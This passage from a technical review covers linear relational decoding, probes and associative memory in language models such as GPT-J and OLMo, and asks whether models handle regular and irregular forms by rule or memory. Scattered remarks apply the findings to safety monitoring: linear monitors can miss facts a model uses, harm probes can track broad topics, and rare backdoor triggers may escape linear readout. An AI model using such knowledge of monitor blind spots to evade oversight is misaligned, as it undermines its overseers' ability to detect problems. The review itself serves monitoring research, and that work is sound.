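This also gives it an advantage over a trained probe or a fitted matrix, which can both memorise their examples. *Inflectional morphology with linear mappings* (2018) used linear maps to convert 672 Latin verb forms to their meanings and back without error, although the verbs came from four different conjugation classes. Such a perfect fit doesn't show whether the map has found a pattern. Hernandez and colleagues did not fit a matrix to the answers, and they measured faithfulness on new subjects, although they chose the best layer separately for each relation.

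### Relations that pass and relations that fail

They tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, and counted only subjects for which the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, they found a robust map, meaning one that reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. The table gives some of their results for GPT-J. Causality is the success rate of a second test, explained below.

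| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to typical food (reversed) | 26 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
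| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Occupation to stereotyped gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Pokémon to its next evolution | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

A linear map decodes past tenses very well, but it also does very well on capitals, which are as arbitrary as chief executives. Arbitrariness therefore can't be what separates the relations it decodes well from those it doesn't. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some relations, especially those whose answers are names of people or companies, have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, since superlatives have 79 and landmarks 91, yet their scores are far apart. How often a fact appears in training and what the model has already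 added to the subject's hidden state probably matter too.

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried recovered more than 6% of those answers. A linear monitor could similarly miss information that a model holds and uses.

The causality test runs the map backwards. If o = βWs + b for Miles Davis and o′ = βWs′ + b for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, then subtracting one from the other gives the change in the hidden state that should turn *trumpet* into *guitar*:

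Δs = s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues left out the factor 1/β, because larger edits worked better. They also inverted only the strongest dimensions of W, since a full inverse magnifies the noise in the weak ones. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. After one such edit, GPT-J gave the past tense of *close* as *walked*.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. For food, the edits worked 97% of the time, but the map reproduced only 51% of the model's answers. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a map can push a model towards an answer without describing how the model normally reaches it.

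The maps can also recover facts that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. It gave the true answer 2% of the time. The map, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time. This is encouraging for detecting false outputs when the model's hidden state encodes the true answer, at least for facts with a good linear map.

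### Morphology without the added vector

To find which part of the affine map accounts for its performance, Xia and Kalita compared the full map with W alone and with addition alone, using prompts made from the word pairs of Gladkova and colleagues. *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example "To fulfill results in a", which the model should complete with *fulfillment*. As before, they computed the derivatives from eight word pairs and left those pairs out of the test.

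On GPT-J, using the full map instead of W alone raised faithfulness only from 90% to 95% on the 14 morphological relations, but from 40% to 61% on the others, which concern meanings and facts. Adding only a vector, either b or the average difference between s and o, worked badly on morphology. The researchers conclude that the matrix produces alternative forms of a word, while the added vector moves from one kind of concept to another. Results were similar on Llama-7b, which has a more common design.

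They also used Llama-7b to test plurals and the colours of things in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For colours, W alone scored 19%, addition alone 45% and the full map 70%. W alone still came much closer to the full map on plurals than on colours, but its 56% on plurals is well below the English average, so "morphology is linear" holds less well outside English.

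Other researchers have changed a model's choice between singular and plural by adjusting a single feature, which is compatible with addition failing on plurals. Adjusting a feature changes a hidden state within one layer, while Xia and Kalita's maps go from an early or middle layer to the last one, where the model may arrange the same information differently. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a direction for plurality within any given layer, which is all that a linear probe needs.

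The scoring is a bigger concern, because faithfulness compares only the first token of each answer. A model may write *happiness* as several tokens, starting with the stem, so a map that only copied the stem would score well. Xia and Kalita found that their map's top answer was the full form for all 42 plurals, but for only 7 of 48 nouns in *-ness*. For 35 of the rest, it was just a stem. Prefixes have a different problem. The correct answers for 50 adjectives beginning with *un-* have only seven different first tokens, so a map can score well using little information about the adjective. The evidence is much stronger for plurals than for *-ness*.

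Faithfulness also depends only on the top answer. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions.

### Regular and irregular forms under the same map

None of these studies compares regular forms such as *walked* with irregular ones such as *went*. Hernandez and colleagues give one score for all their past-tense verbs, and Xia and Kalita list *societies*, *children* and *women* together as noun plurals. Xia and Kalita's study shows that much of English morphology is close to linear, but not that regular forms are more linear than irregular ones.

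The limited evidence suggests that a single linear map can also decode irregular forms. Xia and Kalita say their map handles irregular morphology well, and in their examples its top answers for *child* and *woman* are *children* and *women*. The past-tense map of Hernandez and colleagues failed on about 5% of roughly 60 verbs, or about three. If their list contains more than a few irregular verbs, the map must have got most of those right.

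This may not undermine the comparison, even though an exception is supposed to be something that other cases can't predict. The test holds out less than the one Wu and colleagues used to define irregularity, which removed every form of a verb from the language. Here, the map was fitted without *child*, but the model that computed the hidden state was trained on many examples of *child* and *children*. If the model memorised the pair and its early layers put that information into the hidden state, a linear map fitted without any exceptions could still read it out.

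The model's output layer also helps a linear map decode irregular forms. The map only has to produce a vector near the right token's vector, and the output layer then turns this into *children* or *went*. A form can be spelled irregularly and still have its vector where a regular form's would be.

A safety team therefore can't conclude from a successful linear readout that the underlying concept is rule-like. A linear monitor may also work on a concept made up of memorised cases.

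### Maps that do each other's work

A linear map built to decode one relation may not be specific to that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They used the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, then an extended set of 79 whose meanings overlap more.

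Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Maps for the country of a landmark and the country where people speak a language also worked on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract a coarse property, such as the country something is connected with, rather than a particular relation. The same patterns appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

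Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. This adds to the doubt about first-token scores, since part of the success on *strongest* may come from copying *strong*. Some expected overlaps were missing. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles and one for names, and the age relations showed no overlap.

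A probe for harmful requests might respond to something broader than harm, such as a topic that harmful requests tend to share, or it might detect only one of the several kinds of request that people call harmful. Testing it on other concepts, as well as on new harmful requests, would help reveal either fault.

Because the maps overlap, they also compress well. Storing all 47 separately takes about 788 million numbers, but Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with under a million that decoded the relations more accurately. The shared structure did less well on facts left out of training, scoring 0.42 on the extended set, compared with 0.30 for always guessing each relation's most common answer.

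They then used the shared structure to produce maps for relations it had never been trained on. With ordinary knowledge, this worked only when a very similar relation was in the training set. With arithmetic, after training on some of 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", the structure produced maps for the others that were right 96% of the time. Arithmetic is easier because a rule connects the relations to one another, as it did for Paccanaro and Hinton's digits. Anyone who knows what +3 and +4 do can work out +5, but knowing a country's capital doesn't help with its currency.

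## Why memorised facts can also be read linearly, 2021 to 2026

Capitals are irregular in the same sense as *went*, since no rule leads from France to Paris, yet linear maps decode them well. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the open model OLMo-3-7B, an LRE for capitals matched the model's own answer for 87.5% of countries. An LRE for people's fathers did so for only 7.5% of people.

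The figure for capitals, 21 of 24 countries, is probably a little high because it includes the countries used as worked examples in the prompt and those from which the researchers computed the map. But Hernandez and colleagues got almost the same result on GPT-J with new countries. Both relations are arbitrary, so arbitrariness can't explain the difference between them.

### A lookup table in the form of a matrix

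A single matrix can store arbitrary facts. Suppose France has the vector (1, 0) and Japan has (0, 1), while Paris has (3, 1) and Tokyo has (−2, 5). Call the countries keys and the capitals values. For each pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a small matrix, then add the two matrices:

W = (Paris × France) + (Tokyo × Japan)

The result is a linear map:

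(x, y) → (3x − 2y, x + 5y)

The matrix sends France to (3, 1), which is Paris, and Japan to (−2, 5), which is Tokyo. Any other vectors for the two capitals would have worked as well, so the matrix contains no rule about capitals. For a new country, say Kenya at (0.6, 0.8), it returns (0.2, 4.6), which is 0.6 times Paris plus 0.8 times Tokyo and is unrelated to Nairobi.

Researchers call this an associative memory, and Kohonen described this form of it in 1972. The example works perfectly because the two keys are at right angles. A space with d dimensions has room for only d such keys, so a larger memory has to use keys that overlap. If every key has length 1, looking up key j gives

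W·kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ) vᵢ, summed over every i except j

The first term is the right value, and the rest is interference from other facts. A language model can still predict the right token despite some interference, because that token only has to score higher than every other token. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random keys and values a matrix can store roughly d² facts instead of d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

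Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large random memories. Some matrix retrieves all n facts correctly if d² is above 2n log n, and no matrix does if d² is below it. The formula has a simple explanation. If the right answer scores about 1, a typical wrong answer scores about √n/d in either direction, and the highest of n wrong answers scores about √(2 log n) times as much. The memory fails when this highest wrong score reaches 1:

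√(2n log n) / d = 1

For d = 4,096, the width of GPT-J, the limit is about 630,000 facts. English has around 200 irregular verbs, so their number doesn't prevent a linear map from storing them.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

A linear probe can also fit its training examples without finding a pattern. In 1965, Cover counted the ways a linear classifier can label a set of points "yes" or "no". *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces his argument, which adds the points one at a time.

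Imagine a boundary through the origin that separates the points so far, and add a new point. If the boundary can pass through the new point without changing any other label, then a slight tilt either way gives the new point either label, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the other labels already determine the new one. The number of labellings that split in two equals the number that would be possible with one dimension fewer. If C(p, n) is the number of labellings a linear classifier can reproduce for p points in n dimensions, then

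C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1)

The solution, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) writes out, is

C(p, n) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

In a plane, a line through the origin can reproduce all 4 two-class labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In n dimensions, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin can reproduce every labelling of up to n points and exactly half the labellings of 2n points, as long as the points don't line up by accident.

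A probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights and a threshold, so it could fit a safety team's 1,000 labelled prompts perfectly even if the labels were random. Li and Subramani therefore compared their probes with probes trained on random labels.

Cover also asked when the labels of known points settle the label of a new one. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, give the answer for points in a space with very many dimensions. With up to two examples per dimension, the new label is almost always open, meaning that some boundary that fits all the examples says yes and another says no. With β examples per dimension, where β is above 2, the probability that the label is open is

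1 / (β − 1)

The chance that the training examples leave a new example's label open is one half with three training examples per dimension and one tenth with eleven. A training method may still get an open label right, because it may choose a sensible boundary from the many that fit. The formula also assumes that the labelling is chosen at random from the possible ones, and real labels are not random.

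Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than the hidden state has dimensions. Häberle and Bölcskei show that only the dimensions the data span matter in this case, so a probe may need fewer examples. They also prove that if a new point comes from a part of the data that extends in a direction absent from all the training examples, those examples cannot determine its label, however many there are. A new kind of harmful request could come from such a part. More examples of the old kinds would not help, and only a test on the new kind would reveal the problem.

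Researchers compute an LRE from eight subjects and it works on others, which is a harder test than fitting known items. This makes its success with capitals more puzzling, because an associative memory built from eight countries would be no more useful for a ninth than the small matrix above was for Kenya.

### Recall in two stages

The likely explanation is that the model has already looked up the capital before the linear map begins. As *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out, a feed-forward layer also computes a sum of values:

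output = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ + b

Here x is the hidden state that enters the layer, and the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are learned weights. The layer typically has four times as many keys as x has dimensions. The main difference from the associative memory above is the function f, which is nonlinear and can make a value contribute almost nothing when its key doesn't match x. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

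In Rohweder and colleagues' summary, Meng and colleagues (2022) located the factual associations used in this lookup in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. In 2023, Geva and colleagues and, separately, Nanda and colleagues divided recall into stages. Feed-forward layers first add many of the subject's attributes to its hidden state, based mostly on the subject's name. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention heads extract the relevant attribute. The hidden state for "France" may therefore already contain Paris, French and the euro, regardless of which one the question is about.

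Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how this could make memorised facts linear. In the simplest arrangement, a subject's vector consists of blocks, one for each relation:

France = [Paris | French | euro]

Japan = [Tokyo | Japanese | yen]

A matrix that keeps the first block and discards the others gives the capital of every country, including countries that weren't used to find the matrix. This works because the location of the answer follows a rule, though that rule doesn't help predict the answer itself. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the vectors can have fairly few dimensions, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects.

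They then tested whether training produces this arrangement. They invented 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, and for each relation paired subjects with answers at random, so there was no pattern to find. Single-layer transformers with 128 dimensions memorised all 65,536 facts. Linear maps fitted to some of the subjects decoded the answers for other subjects almost perfectly.

In a control experiment, the researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the model. These models could also memorise everything, although they needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. Linear readout from the subject vectors necessarily fell to chance, because vectors fixed before training can't contain any facts. Readout from later hidden states, a more informative test, was only moderate. Two models can therefore memorise the same random facts equally well and still differ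 in how many of those facts a linear map can recover.

In another test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts with new random ones, rewrote the subject vectors to match, and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so this layer had learned to select an answer instead of storing particular answers. When they made a model too small to hold all its facts, 78 to 84% of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject.

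The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps to three of them, using facts from Wikipedia that each model could recall. At the best layer, the maps got the first token of the answer right 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers, as expected if earlier layers gradually add attributes to the subject. But these results show only that the information is present. They did not test whether the models use it in this form.

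A full-sized model could also store facts elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store them in its attention or feed-forward weights. Rohweder and colleagues point out that lookup and the block arrangement are compatible, because early layers could look up the facts and write them into blocks for later layers to read.

Whether a model has memorised something therefore doesn't determine whether a linear map can read it. Among memorised facts, a linear map can read countries' capitals but mostly can't read who people's fathers are. Among things that follow a rule, it can read regular English plurals but not the colour of an Othello stone.

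### How often the model has seen the fact

Capitals are also much more common in text than the names of people's fathers. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference in frequency explains which relations become linear. They used 24 of the factual relations of Hernandez and colleagues and three models, GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. For OLMo, whose training data are public, they searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often each subject and its object, such as France and Paris, appeared in the same training sequence. They repeated the comparison at eight points during training.

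Average co-occurrence correlated at 0.82 with the quality of a relation's map. The correlation was lower for how often the subject appeared (0.66) or the object appeared (0.59). Quality here means causality, the success rate of edits made with the map. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs co-occurred more often than a certain threshold:

| Model | Approximate co-occurrences per pair |
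|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps by then. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many examples as the larger one, which suggests that model size matters. However, Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from three models.

The most useful exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. A model can evidently learn facts from a few dozen mentions without storing them in a form one linear map captures.

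How well the linear maps work also helps predict how often an object appears in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate this frequency from measures of the maps' quality and the model's confidence and accuracy. On relations left out of its training, its estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. When it was trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, the figure was 65%, compared with 42% using confidence and accuracy alone. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's mother.

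Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that frequency causes linearity. To test that, they would have had to train new models on altered data, which was too expensive. Common facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the number of possible answers.

The 0.82 correlation may also overstate how well frequency predicts what a monitor can read, since edits often succeed where readout fails. Rohweder and colleagues compared co-occurrence with faithfulness, which measures readout, on OLMo-3-7B and found a correlation of only 0.46. This figure is more relevant to a linear monitor, but it isn't directly comparable with 0.82 because they used a newer model, a somewhat different set of relations and a rank correlation.

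### Predicting linearity without the relation

If the model looks up a subject's attributes before dealing with the question, it should be possible to predict which relations are linear without mentioning any relation. Rohweder and colleagues tried this with a prompt such as "France is known for". They calculated the derivatives of the model's output, as for an LRE, but at other countries and with this neutral prompt. Their readout, which they call an entity lens, is

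lens(s) = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Here s is the hidden state for France, sᵢ is the hidden state for another country, and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives at that country. Subtracting sᵢ removes much of what countries have in common. The lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers recorded the rank of the model's answer to the real question, such as Paris for the capital of France. They scored each relation by the typical rank across subjects.

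Across 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LRE. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out any one type of subject, such as people. So the success of a linear map seems to depend largely on what the model has already added to the subject's hidden state, and less on whether the relation is simple.

The correlation was weaker on other models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69 in six of them. On Qwen3-8B, it was only 0.34 until Rohweder and colleagues put a line break before the prompt, which raised it to 0.66. A simpler readout, which applies the model's output layer directly to the hidden state, did better on Qwen3-8B (0.79) but much worse on OLMo-3-7B (0.21).

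The number of possible answers explains why the lens predicts some relations badly. Maps for a landmark's continent did better than expected, and there are only a few continents. Merullo and colleagues had dropped this relation from their study because the answer was Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks. Maps for people's universities also did better than predicted, but OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that always gave this token would score 0.59, the same as the LRE.

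Faithfulness for the father, mother and chief executive relations was 26 to 38 percentage points lower than the lens predicted. Nearly every person or company in these relations has a different answer, and there are hundreds of answers. Each country also has its own capital, but the data contain only 24 capitals. Rohweder and colleagues measured how many subjects share each answer, which correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36). Adjusting for it raised the lens's correlation with faithfulness slightly, to 0.76, so the lens's predictions did not simply reflect how few answers a relation has.

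An LRE adds a constant b to a term βWs, in which a matrix W multiplies the subject's hidden state s. Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part does, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil. The LRE for capitals produced the correct capital for 12 of them. When they replaced its βWs with the βWs from the LRE for largest cities, it still produced 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone produced none. When they made the opposite replacement in the LRE for largest cities, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. It seems that the constant mostly specifies the question, while the matrix brings out what the subject's hidden state contains. If so, neither part has to encode a rule that leads from countries to capitals.

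### Rare items

OLMo-3-7B named all 22 capitals correctly, so the LRE missed ten that the model could give. The LRE was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset but only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues had added, which appear less often in text. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they fit the results on frequency. Its errors included Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, Geneva for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan.

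These errors would be hard to notice in an average over a whole relation, because the common countries do well. A linear monitor could similarly work on the common cases of a concept, including memorised ones, but miss rare cases that the model still acts on.

This weakness matters more for hidden triggers, which are rare by design, than for irregular verbs, which tend to be common. We can't use Merullo and colleagues' thresholds to estimate how many training examples a trigger would need, because those thresholds come from facts scattered through ordinary text, while a backdoor usually comes from a short period of concentrated training.

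## Looking for rules and exceptions inside language models, 2024 to 2026

A linear map can decode both memorised capital cities and regular comparatives, so decoding alone can't show whether a language model processes *walked* and *went* differently. Several researchers have tested for this difference directly, by giving models invented words or removing parts of the network. They found no clean division between a mechanism for rules and a store of exceptions. Most of their results better fit a continuum, in which some weights are used for many words or tasks and others for only a few.

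### What a random-label control measures

A probe that reads tense correctly may only have memorised which words are past. The random-label controls that Li and Subramani used to check for this follow a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which gives each probe a score:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose the labels are "past" and "not past", and 80 of the 100 test words also appeared in training. The real probe gets 95 right. The control probe has no pattern to find, but if it can memorise words, it gets the 80 it saw in training right and guesses about 10 of the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy is then about 0.90, so selectivity, the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, is only about 0.05, and the real probe could have been memorising words too. If the control probe had scored 0.50, selectivity would be 0.45, and memorisation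 could not explain most of the real probe's success.

In the 19 models that Li and Subramani tested in English, the inflection probes passed this test easily, while the probes for verb identity had a selectivity close to zero. The low selectivity is less surprising given that, to match *sang* with *sing*, a probe has to learn an answer for that particular word, which is nearly the same task as learning a random label for it. There are also far more verbs than inflections, which Li and Subramani acknowledge could explain part of the gap.

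They also tried probes with an extra nonlinear layer. These were more accurate than linear probes at identifying the verb but less selective, because they memorised more. A safety team that replaces a linear monitor with a more flexible one could run into the same problem.

Selectivity is an average over many words, though, so a few irregular verbs could behave differently without changing it much. Training a probe on ordinary cases and testing it only on exceptions is more informative.

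### A direction that also works for exceptions

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) looked for rules and exceptions in the choice between *a* and *an*. The choice depends on how the next word sounds, which its first letter usually reveals. Exceptions include *hour*, which takes *an*, and *university*, which takes *a*. Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 ordinary words, such as *banana* and *apple*, using the vector the model looks up for each word before its first layer. When tested on the exceptions, the classifier got 41 of 41 right for a Llama model, 39 of 41 for a Qwen model and 49 of 50 for a Gemma model. A classifier that relied on the first letter would have got all of them wrong.

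A new classifier trained on the word vectors with this direction removed did no better than chance on ordinary words. So this single direction seems to hold almost all of the information.

To test whether the models use the direction, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial word vectors that resembled real ones, changing only how far each vector pointed along the direction. They put each invented word into a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate the sentence into English. Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between *a* and *an*, so the sentence gave no clue about which to use. As the vectors pointed further along the direction, the models' preference shifted from *a* to *an*. The models can't have memorised which article goes with each word, because the words were invented.

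Kim and Lee call this behaviour rule-like generalisation, but they don't claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. Memory probably still plays a part. A model trained on text has no access to the sound of *hour*, so it presumably learned from phrases like "an hour" that the word belongs in the same group as *apple*. The model stores this separate fact about one word along a direction that all words share. The same direction did not help with explicit questions about how words sound, which suggests that it relates more to choosing an article than to pronunciation in general.

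This is the favourable case for a harm monitor. A probe trained on obviously harmful requests could also catch a harmful request that looks harmless, if the model represents it on the harmful side of the same direction.

### Rules against stored examples

English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), while those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) uses these endings to compare GPT-J with two much simpler programs fitted to GPT-J's training text.

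The rule program infers rules, such as "use *-ity* after *-tive*", and applies the most reliable one that matches. The analogy program stores all known adjectives and their nouns. For a new adjective, it adds up the similarity to every stored adjective that takes *-ity*, does the same for *-ness*, and chooses the suffix with the higher total. Each program has one version that counts every word once and another that counts every occurrence, which gives common words more influence.

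The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns appeared in the training text. The table shows how often each program chose the same noun as GPT-J, averaged over 12 prompts.

| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
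| *-ish* | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *-ive* | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| *-ous* | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The two regular endings don't help identify the mechanism, because both programs always make the same prediction for them. On the variable endings, the analogy program that counts every occurrence matches GPT-J best, although its lead over the corresponding rule program is not statistically significant for *-ive*. The programs differ on the invented adjective *pepulative*. Most known adjectives in *-lative* take *-ity*, so the rule program predicts *-ity*. But *manipulative* is a close neighbour, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for *manipulativity*. The analogy program that counts occurrences therefore predicts *-ness*, as does GPT-J.

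GPT-J might still use a rule for regular endings and analogy for the others, much as the words-and-rules theory proposes for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this using real nouns. If a rule produces *selfishness*, they argue, the model's confidence in that noun shouldn't depend on how often it occurs in the training text. They measured confidence as the gap in log probability between the noun that occurs in the training text and the alternative that doesn't. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about nouns that occurred at most ten times. This held for all ten endings, though the effect was smaller for the most regular ones.

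Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. The result is evidence against a rule that ignores individual words, but weaker evidence for stored examples, since frequency also affects networks that store nothing separately. Even the best analogy program disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten of the invented adjectives with variable endings, so the program only roughly describes what the model does.

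The difference between counting distinct words and counting every occurrence may matter more for safety. When 22 English speakers judged the same invented adjectives, the analogy program that counted each word once matched their judgments best, scoring 0.76 for *-ive* and 0.64 for *-ous*. GPT-J scored 0.63 and 0.50, and GPT-4, a later and larger model, scored only 0.44 and 0.40. People seem to rely on how many different words follow a pattern, while these models give more weight to how often each word appears in their training data. If the same is true of safety training, a few examples repeated many times could influence a model more than a wide variety of examples would.

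### German articles

German has six singular forms of *the*, and the right one depends on the noun's gender and grammatical case. The same form can go with more than one combination of the two. *Der* goes with a masculine noun that is the subject of a sentence (*der Mann*, "the man") and with a feminine noun in the genitive or dative case (*der Frau*, "of the woman" or "to the woman").

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used this overlap to look for memorisation. They hid the article in a sentence and calculated how each weight would have to change for the model to prefer a different one. They trained a small network on many such calculations to extract a single direction of change in the weights, for example one that changes the case of feminine nouns from genitive to accusative and so replaces *der* with *die*. They also trained it to leave all other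 combinations of gender and case alone. They then changed the model's weights slightly in that direction and recorded which articles became more likely.

In GermanBERT, a change from genitive to accusative for feminine nouns raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points for feminine genitives. It also raised it by 0.66 points for masculine subjects such as *der Mann*, which it should not have affected. In sentences with few clues to gender or case, the rise was 0.18 points. Part of the effect therefore followed the word *der*, which feminine genitives and masculine subjects share, rather than the grammar. Drechsel and colleagues found a similar mixture of grammatical and word-based effects in most of their six models and conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

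They also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most for each change. When two changes swapped the same pair of articles in different grammatical settings, the highest overlap averaged 75 to 90%, depending on the pair. Among changes that involved different articles, it averaged 39%. But this overlap is weak evidence of memorisation, because even a model that followed a perfect rule would need some weights to produce the word *der* or *die*, and every swap of those two words would involve them.

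Most of the shifts were smaller than one percentage point, because the researchers kept the doses low to avoid damaging the models. LLaMA, the largest model tested at about 3 billion parameters, showed less of the unwanted spread. The study gives good reason to doubt that these models follow a strict rule, but it doesn't show how much of their success depends on memory.

### Irregular verbs in GPT-2 and invented verbs in Gemma

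If irregular verbs have to be memorised, a model might need more of its parts to handle them. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for the smallest set of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that could choose the right verb form. Africa replaced the outputs of all the other heads with outputs recorded from random prompts, then added heads back as long as they improved performance. In the simplest condition ("Alice walks"), 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the whole model. In the irregular condition, it took 97 heads to reach 0.82, compared with 0.93 for the whole model.

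Africa suggests that the model handles irregular verbs using knowledge of individual words spread across many heads, but the experiment doesn't really support this. Its irregular example is the choice between *eat* and *eats*, but *eat* is irregular only in the past tense. Putting a word like "Surprisingly" before "Alice" also raised the number of heads to 82, even though no irregular verb was involved. Africa also reports the whole model's accuracy on irregular verbs as 0.62 in one set of results and 0.93 in another.

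In *Rule or Rote?*, the second of three blog posts, Blackwell reports small, informal experiments from 2026 that address the past tense more directly. Blackwell gave five models invented verbs such as *blick* and *plim* in a version of the wug test and measured how often they added *-ed*. Gemma-2-9B, the largest, did so 76% of the time for invented verbs and 100% for familiar ones. The four smaller models did so 53 to 62% of the time for invented verbs and 96 to 100% for familiar ones.

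Blackwell's standard for a real rule, that it treat familiar and invented verbs alike, is too strict, since the children in Berko's original test also fell well short of it. A reader pointed out to Blackwell that tokenization also complicates the test. *Walked* may be a single token, while an invented verb is split into several, so the model may do worse because of the split and not because it lacks a rule. Blackwell proposes repeating the test on a model that reads one letter at a time. The small Spanish networks of Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues came close to this and still failed to extend an irregular pattern as people do, so tokenization is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

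The amount of training text in a language probably matters as well. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on 30 invented words in each of several languages. Accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. The researchers made each word by changing the first consonant of a real one, so models could also have succeeded by copying the real word's ending.

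Blackwell then looked inside the models with a probe trained to tell regular verbs from irregular ones. The probe was right only 62% of the time, whereas Blackwell would expect 85 to 95% for a clean category. This suggests that the models have no general label for exceptions, but the words-and-rules theory doesn't require one, because the stored form *went* is enough to block the rule. If irregular verbs have little in common apart from being irregular, a linear probe should have trouble grouping them.

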